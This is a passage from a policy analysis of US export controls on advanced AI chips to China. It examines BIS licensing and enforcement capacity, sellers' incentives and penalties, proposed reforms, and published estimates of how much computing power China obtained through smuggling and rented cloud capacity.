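Chinese company records linked New Matrix's owners to Wise Road Capital, a private equity fund. BIS had put the fund on the Entity List in 2024 for allegedly helping Beijing acquire sensitive semiconductor companies (Mills, 2026, *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*). Reporters also found an empty office at the address of a second approved company (Tom's Hardware, *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*).

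New Matrix's age, address and website match red flags in BIS's own May 2025 guidance, and the journalists found them with public records and a visit. The empty office does not prove that New Matrix is a front, since a young company may register one address and work at another, or may still be fitting out its premises. A link to a listed fund does not automatically bar a sale either, because BIS's affiliates rule applies to companies at least half owned by listed ones. New Matrix would also be building computers for other people, so BIS needed to know its customers as well as its owners. The reporting does not establish how many chips New Matrix was allowed to handle, or that it received any.

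In its published reply, the Commerce Department said that the January rule imposes "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants for H200 licences. That is true, but the department didn't explain in the reply what BIS checked about New Matrix. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, told the Times she doubted whether either the department or Nvidia was doing enough to make sure buyers followed the licence terms.

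BIS staff may also have been short of time. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter as saying that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. The House committee's Republican majority says Nvidia's requests named "possible chip-smuggling fronts" as intermediaries, though a company named in a request did not necessarily get a licence.

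### BIS's staff and the sites to inspect

BIS is small for the amount of trade it regulates. Congress gave it $191 million a year for financial years 2023 to 2025 and about $235 million for 2026. Its special agents, who number fewer than 200, investigate violations of every kind of export control. It also has about a dozen export control officers posted abroad. As of 2024, one officer in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia.

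In the financial year 2023, BIS carried out roughly 1,500 end-use checks, in which officials confirm that a foreign buyer is genuine or still has what it bought. These checks covered everything BIS controls, including aircraft parts and machine tools. Malaysia has 117 approved data-centre projects. Visiting each of them twice a year would take 234 checks, almost a sixth of the worldwide total. If the Singapore officer made two site visits a week for 48 weeks, the total would be 96, too few to visit every Malaysian project once.

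A single visit can also be a large job, since a buyer with 100,000 H200s has 12,500 eight-chip servers, possibly in several buildings.

American officials can check a buyer of licensed chips in China only with the cooperation of China's Commerce Ministry. The ministry can delay a visit, which gives the buyer time to prepare. This is a bigger difficulty than the number of buyers, since BIS could send someone to inspect ten companies in a few weeks. BIS can threaten to stop further licences, but that threat is less effective against a government that is already turning away chips BIS has approved.

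Licensing also takes up staff. BIS handled almost 38,000 applications in the 2023 financial year, taking 33 days on average. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck and that one official called the backlog the longest in more than thirty years. The November 2026 rule has since required licences for most advanced AI chips going to five more countries. BIS could assign more staff to those applications, but that might leave fewer to check buyers.

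### What sellers stand to gain and lose

BIS cannot visit most buyers, so it relies on sellers to vet them. Critics argue that sellers are badly placed to do this because they earn money on every sale and are seldom penalized when a customer turns out to be a smuggler. The first point is clearly right, since selling 10,000 H200s at $25,000 each brings in $250 million. A thorough investigation of the buyer costs a tiny fraction of that.

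The second point depends on how large the fines are and how often BIS imposes them. For a civil violation BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of the transaction, or about $370,000 if that is more. Three recent cases against large companies, none of them involving AI chips, produced substantial penalties:

| Company | What it supplied | Sales involved | Penalty | Penalty as a share of annual revenue |
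|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | Hard drives for Huawei | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 4% |
| Cadence, 2025 | Chip-design software for a Chinese military university | $45 million | $140 million | 3% |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | Chip-making equipment for the Chinese chipmaker SMIC | $126 million | $252 million | 0.9% |

Cadence's total includes criminal penalties. These penalties are small compared with annual revenue. Even in the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia took in more than $300 million a day on average. But the incentive to break the rules depends on how the penalty compares with the profit on the illegal sales. BIS estimated that Seagate's fine was more than twice its profit on those sales, while Cadence and Applied Materials paid more than their illegal sales had brought in.

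A company thinking only about money would also consider its chance of being caught. Suppose it earns a profit of *m* on each dollar of sales and faces the maximum fine of two dollars. A careless sale pays off on average if the chance of a fine is below:

*m* / 2

Nvidia keeps roughly 70 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of making its products, so the chance of a fine would have to be at least 35 per cent to deter it. For a server maker that keeps 10 cents, a 5 per cent chance would be enough. The existing maximum fine is a serious threat to a company like Super Micro. If BIS found it liable for the $510 million of servers that allegedly went to China, the fine could reach $1.02 billion, about twenty times its profit on those servers at a 10 per cent margin.

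Sellers further up the supply chain probably face a low chance of a fine. When Nvidia sells chips to an American server maker, it usually breaks no rule, even if a customer later smuggles the servers. Lenovo sold to Hsu inside the United States and says he deceived the company. By Dennis's count, prosecutors charged eleven people in four AI chip cases between November 2025 and October 2026, but no large chip designer or server maker. The critics' argument is therefore strongest for Nvidia, which has the highest profit margin and is usually furthest from the illegal shipment.

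The US government also makes money from the sales it reviews. If the 25 per cent tariff applied to the full $2.4 billion that Nvidia sold in one quarter, it raised $600 million, more than twice BIS's annual budget. The money does not go to BIS, but it gives the administration a reason to want the sales approved.

Companies can reply that when chips are scarce, they can refuse a doubtful buyer and sell to someone else, so a careless sale adds much less profit than the calculation above assumes. This argument is weak for the H200, because its licence conditions require the exporter to show that American customers already have enough. Nvidia says its licences came with "strict conditions and limited volumes", and AMD says it complies with the law and has rigorous procedures. Nvidia has also warned that commercially unworkable conditions would push Chinese buyers towards non-American chips. But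 this concerns how strict the rules should be, and a thorough check of a company like New Matrix would hardly have made the trade unworkable.

A compliance failure can have consequences other than fines. Nvidia created a board committee on national security and export controls in November, days after Jensen Huang's resignation, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). That month it also began to require tracking software from many foreign cloud providers. The Megaspeed scandal thus seems to have changed Nvidia's behaviour without a fine from BIS, but not every bad customer will attract that much publicity.

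### Proposals to strengthen enforcement

Larger fines would mainly affect sellers with high margins. If Congress raised the maximum from twice the value of the sale to four times, a 17.5 per cent chance of a fine would be enough to deter Nvidia in the example, down from 35 per cent. BIS would still have to show that the seller had violated a rule. The due-diligence duties in the November 2026 rule may therefore matter more than a higher maximum, because a chip exporter can now be at fault simply for never asking who owned its customer.

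Rewards for informants would make violators more likely to be caught. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, introduced in April 2025 by Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information. On a fine as large as Applied Materials', that would be $25 million to $76 million, enough to tempt a well-paid sales manager. An informant who exposed a shell company might get nothing, because such companies can rarely pay a fine.

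More staff would help BIS regardless of which penalties it can impose. The administration asked Congress to increase the agency's budget by $112 million, to $303 million, for the financial year 2026, and Congress granted $44 million of the increase. New officers abroad need language skills and the host country's consent, so it will take time to turn the money into more inspections.

Another bill, Mast's AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress block exports of AI chips to adversaries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026, after adding a two-year ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China (Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026)). Lawmakers could then stop a sale that BIS had approved too quickly, but they have no inspectors of their own and would judge buyers largely from the same applications as BIS.

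## Estimates of how much computing power reached China

Nobody keeps a public record of smuggled chips, so researchers estimate the total from the cases that come to light. The most detailed estimate comes from an April 2026 study by Epoch AI, which covers smuggling through the end of 2025. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, and it gives a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The study counts only chips that physically entered China, not those rented abroad.

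Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. A smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China, so counting chips at either point should give roughly the same answer.

### Counting the alleged diversions

The first method starts with a list of alleged smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. These cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, so two unproven cases make up almost nine-tenths of the total. The Hao Global case, which led to a guilty plea, accounts for fewer than 1,800.

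Epoch AI then discounts the doubtful claims. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers reached China, as did between none and all of the 50,000 chips Nvidia could not find in its first audit of Megaspeed. It takes off roughly another 20 per cent for inaccurate reporting. Finally, it divides by the share of smuggling it thinks has been detected, so if only a quarter has been detected, the true total is four times the known amount.

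Epoch AI runs these steps as a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input and records the spread of results. A simplified version needs only the midpoint of each range, with every chip in the smaller cases assumed to have arrived:

| | Alleged H100-equivalents | Share assumed to have reached China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 141,000 | 75% | 106,000 |
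| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 50% | 55,000 |
| All other cases | 30,000 | 100% | 30,000 |
| Total | 282,000 | | 191,000 |

Taking off 20 per cent for inaccurate reporting leaves about 153,000. With a detection rate of 25 per cent, the estimate is:

153,000 / 0.25 = 612,000 H100-equivalents

The full simulation gives a somewhat lower median of 530,000, with a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that spread comes from the detection rate, which matters far more than whether the Megaspeed allegations are true:

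| Detection rate | Estimate | Estimate if no Megaspeed chips went to China |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 | 1,090,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 | 434,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 | 136,000 |

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI chose a median of 25 per cent partly because researchers have put detection at about 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. It thinks these are better comparisons than drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a company once can go through its books and find earlier shipments. The argument is reasonable for a company like Super Micro, which keeps invoices, but less convincing for a dealer who pays cash and changes companies every few months. Epoch AI gives the range as 10 to 80 per cent in its main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a footnote.

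Dividing by a detection rate also magnifies mistakes in the list. At a rate of 25 per cent, each chip wrongly included adds four to the total. Nvidia now says it has found substantially all of Megaspeed's chips. If Nvidia is right, the simplified estimate falls by almost 180,000. Some chips may also have been counted twice. Epoch AI treated the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases as separate because Megaspeed's reported suppliers were Nvidia and Aivres, but the December 2026 indictment links the two.

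Other allegations would raise the estimate. The Information's sources say Alice Huang helped to move about 240,000 banned chips into China. If each was at least as fast as an H100 and none was already on Epoch AI's list, the alleged total would nearly double. The final estimate should rise by less than that, because the model's allowance for undetected smuggling would already cover some of these chips.

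### Counting the dealers in China

The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In the summer of 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 dealers but spoke to only 25, and the New York Times found nearly 100 but spoke to only 11. For that year, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips.

These ranges are so wide that an ordinary average would mostly reflect the largest dealers. For a rough calculation it is better to use the geometric midpoint, the square root of the lowest value times the highest. This gives about 75 dealers and 1,565 chips per dealer:

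75 × 1,565 ≈ 117,000 chips

Epoch AI assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through dealers and that users arrange the rest themselves, so the total for 2024 becomes:

117,000 / 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips

The real model allows for a few dealers who sell far more than the typical one. It also raises the limit on sales per dealer for April to July 2025, when US restrictions cut off the H20 and, according to the Financial Times, one company sold almost $400 million of chips. Over both years, the dealer method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

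Epoch AI averaged the results of the two methods, giving more weight to the one based on diversions, and estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents. The combined range starts at 290,000, above the lower bound of either method. Averaging narrows a range in this way when the errors in the two methods tend to cancel out, which is plausible here because the methods use largely different evidence. The first depends mainly on the Super Micro indictment and Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, and the second on other newspapers' investigations of dealers in China. Cases that appear in both make up only about 9,000 of the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000, which seems a little too confident given that its diversion method alone allows for a total as low as 180,000.

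### Why the other estimates are not independent

Two earlier estimates come fairly close to Epoch AI's. The first is from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper gives a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, and describes its model as an extrapolation from known cases.

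The second is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by a newsletter on Chinese technology after the Super Micro indictment in March 2026. The medians, in H100-equivalents, are:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The three estimates share inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and counted every chip as an H100, although CNAS had assumed that about a third were slower A100s. Epoch AI used the CNAS assumptions about dealers in its second method. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, the mistake affects all three estimates. Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk's analyst, Aqib Zakaria, also gave Epoch AI feedback on its study.

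Epoch AI's total for 2025 is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch AI counts about 30 per cent more chips. It also assumes that about half of them were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, each worth roughly 2.5 H100s, whereas ChinaTalk assumes a smaller share.

A single case can also change these models' estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 until the Super Micro news raised it by 30 per cent. In an older forecast, *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) expected about 5,500 advanced chips to be smuggled in during 2025 if smugglers tried to operate on a large scale and the authorities took no new measures. Epoch AI's median for that year is 280,000 chips, well above the 200,000 at the top of their 95 per cent range. Grunewald and Aird foresaw both of the main methods, shell companies placing small orders and cloud companies placing large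 ones, but not how many chips would be smuggled.

### Trade statistics and newer figures

Trade statistics offer a check that does not depend on indictments or interviews with dealers. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, another Epoch AI study, compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy between 57,000 and 102,000 chips, at $250,000 to $450,000 for an eight-chip server. That is compatible with Epoch AI's larger total, since Malaysia is only one of several routes, but customs records can also disagree for reasons other than smuggling.

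Nanos and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis in December 2026, found that China recorded 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan did, an even larger mismatch. They explain that China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them. A server made in Taiwan and sold through Malaysia therefore counts as Taiwanese when it reaches China. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but the average price of servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian data was $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests that they were AI servers.

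They put the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. Some of that could be lawful, because licensed H200s made in Taiwan would produce the same mismatch. But only tens of thousands of H200s seem to have reached the mainland. At $25,000 each, they would explain perhaps $1 billion or $2 billion of the total.

The highest recent figure also comes from SemiAnalysis. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, wrote that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China, not counting models that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that is:

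1,500,000 kW / 1.4 kW ≈ 1.07 million chips

Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted SemiAnalysis's power estimate into "up to 1.5 million" chips, assuming that each draws only one kilowatt. Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips would draw about 650 megawatts, less than half of SemiAnalysis's figure. The two estimates may be compatible, because SemiAnalysis published in November 2026 and Epoch AI stopped counting at the end of 2025. Outsiders cannot easily check SemiAnalysis's figure because it comes from a commercial model, sold to subscribers, of where chips are made and installed.

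Hardly any of this trade appears in documents that name the chips. The 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate would have cost about $14 billion at $30,000 each. The shipments that C4ADS traced were worth $13.4 million, about 0.1% of that.

### Adding the rented chips

In November 2026 Grunewald wrote that smuggled and remotely accessed chips "probably make up almost half of China's AI compute". The main uncertainty in such an estimate is how much computing power Chinese companies rent.

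ChinaTalk estimated it by adding up known foreign data centres, including ByteDance's cluster with the American company Oracle in Johor, and allowing for undiscovered ones. All four major American cloud providers declined to say how much of their capacity serves Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's result, about 1.03 million H100-equivalents with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, makes rental the largest source of Chinese computing power:

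| Source | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Rented or used remotely abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 32% |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 16% |
| Total | 2,842,000 | 100% |

On these figures, smuggled and remotely used chips make up 52 per cent of the total. A colleague at ChinaTalk separately estimated how much computing power China's AI companies need and also got about 2.8 million. This supports the total but not how it is split between sources, since a training run needs the same computing power whether the chips are smuggled or rented.

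King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated upper and lower bounds on how much US computing power Chinese companies rent. Chip companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide from 2022 to 2025. King subtracted chips sold to China, chips sold to companies that do not rent them out, and the capacity that American AI developers use, which left about 9 million for rent. This is an extreme upper bound because it assumes that nobody else rents any. The lower bound, based on reported deals, is 670,000, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it.

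If King's lower bound replaces ChinaTalk's figure for rentals, the combined share falls to 45 per cent. The share is about 53 per cent with Epoch AI's higher smuggling estimate and its lower figure for China's other chips. "Almost half" is therefore a fair summary of the published estimates, though both parts of the total are uncertain.

### A third of China's chips, 3 per cent of the world's

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is roughly a third of the computing power inside China and about 3 per cent of the world's. The share of China's total can make the policy look like a failure, even though the global share suggests only a minor leak.

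The smuggled share of China's computing power is also very uncertain. According to Epoch AI, China had acquired roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports or domestic production. Smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of its total stock at the bottom of the 90 per cent range and more than half at the top. CNAS instead estimated the smuggled share of computing power newly acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 per cent for chips suited to training models and 6 per cent for those suited to running them.

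The smuggled share of China's total AI computing power is a seriously flawed measure of enforcement because it rises when export controls reduce legal sales. If the United States had blocked all 460,000 H100-equivalents that China bought legally, and smugglers had still brought in 660,000, the smuggled share would have risen from 35 to 47 per cent with no increase in smuggling. Something like this happened in 2025, when the restriction on the H20 reduced legal supply and gave buyers a stronger reason to smuggle.

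China's share of the world total is more useful for comparing it with the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and that their share had been falling. Including smuggled chips would raise the share to between 8 and 9 per cent. Even a small share can be a lot of hardware. The 660,000 H100-equivalents are comparable to all the computing power that xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time, and a weapons laboratory might need only a few hundred chips.

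### What China would have had without the controls

Even an exact count of smuggled chips would not measure the effect of the controls, because it would leave out the chips that the controls stopped Chinese companies from buying. The 660,000 chips could be a small fraction of what buyers wanted, if the controls were effective, or most of it, if they were not.

One rough guide is how much China used to buy. Before the first controls in 2022, it accounted for about 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, and the share later fell to 13 per cent, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*. That revenue included products other than AI chips. American demand has also grown enormously since then, so China's share might have fallen anyway. The table therefore tries three shares of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, and takes 1.2 million as what China obtained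 without smuggling:

| China's share without controls | China's stock without controls | Shortfall before smuggling | Part of the shortfall that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 4.4 million | 3.2 million | 21% |
| 15% | 3.0 million | 1.8 million | 37% |
| 11% | 2.2 million | 1.0 million | 66% |

In all three cases, the controls reduced the number of chips in China, even after smuggling. They would have had no net effect only if China's share without them had been about 9 per cent or less. The calculation leaves out one effect that would make the loss larger. Without controls, Chinese companies would probably have bought fewer domestic chips, so some of the 1.2 million replaced Nvidia's products.

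The H20 gives more direct evidence, because Chinese companies paid for it. They spent almost $18 billion on H20s and got about 220,000 H100-equivalents. At $25,000 each, the same money would have bought 720,000 H100s. The rules therefore left these buyers with around 500,000 fewer H100-equivalents, three-quarters of Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling, and this reduction did not depend on catching smugglers. The loss was mainly in training. ChinaTalk points out that the H20 has unusually fast memory and is arguably better than the H100 at running finished models.

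### Prices, delays and usable clusters

Buyers of smuggled chips also get less computing power for their money. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so a fixed budget buys between a third and a half fewer chips. Grunewald and Aird had expected the costs of smuggling to reduce computing power per dollar by about 3 per cent for buyers using cloud companies as fronts and 20 per cent for those using shell companies. If smugglers could easily have brought in more chips, competition among dealers should have pushed the premium down towards those costs. The high premium suggests that enforcement, or a general shortage of chips, was limiting supply.

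Chinese buyers with enough money had to wait only about five months for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia began shipping them at the very end of 2024, and by May 2025 several Chinese distributors were selling B200s to companies that supply data centres, according to the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. Smuggling took longer to reach a large scale. Grunewald and Aird expected only hundreds of restricted chips to enter China in 2023, when buyers could still import A800s and H800s legally for most of the year.

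Chips scattered among many owners cannot train one large model. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. If every buyer had ordered 300, the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate would be spread over more than 1,500 owners. The chips were probably less scattered than that, because the Super Micro servers alone held about 80,000 and most of those may have gone to a few large customers.

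Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, and according to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them. None of the estimates includes the number of chips that still work.

ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can train large models on rented chips abroad, because of the delay in sending signals over long distances. This argument is less persuasive, because the chips need fast connections to each other but not to the engineers, who can be thousands of kilometres away. ByteDance's planned cluster of 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would be large enough for serious training, and Nvidia could service it.

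### How effective were the controls?

Supporters of the controls can point to the gap in computing power between China and the United States. King writes that the controls "appear to be working" on the whole, because in 2026 China will own less than 5 per cent of the American total. China cannot quickly close the gap with its own chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that Huawei would produce only about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2 per cent in 2027, even on generous assumptions about its factories. On this view, smuggling is an expensive way for China to recover a modest part of the computing power that the controls denied it.

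The case against the controls starts from the computing power Chinese companies can use, which is more than they own. ChinaTalk estimates this at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about 14 per cent of the world total, and the fastest of those chips are mostly smuggled or rented. China also seems to have smuggled about as much computing power as it bought legally from foreign companies. If the controls were meant to keep the best chips from particular users, such as the army, they have largely failed, because the market can supply 300 B200s within months of their release.

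Rhodium Group projects that in 2027 the United States will have six times as much computing power as Chinese companies can use. If Washington stopped chip smuggling, enforced the limits on remote access and withdrew the H200 licences, it would have twelve times as much. Without those measures, these three sources would therefore supply about half of China's computing power that year. By 2030 the ratio would be between five and seventeen to one, depending on how fast China expands its own chip production. Opponents of tighter controls, including Jensen Huang, argue that such controls would speed up that expansion.

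The estimates fit best with the view that controls deprived China of a great deal of computing power up to 2025, but that smuggling and rentals made up for a substantial part of that loss. The size of that part depends mainly on the share of smuggling that investigators detect and the amount of computing power that foreign cloud providers rent to Chinese customers, and nobody has measured either. The rented amount should become easier to determine because the November 2026 rule requires data centres to identify those customers.
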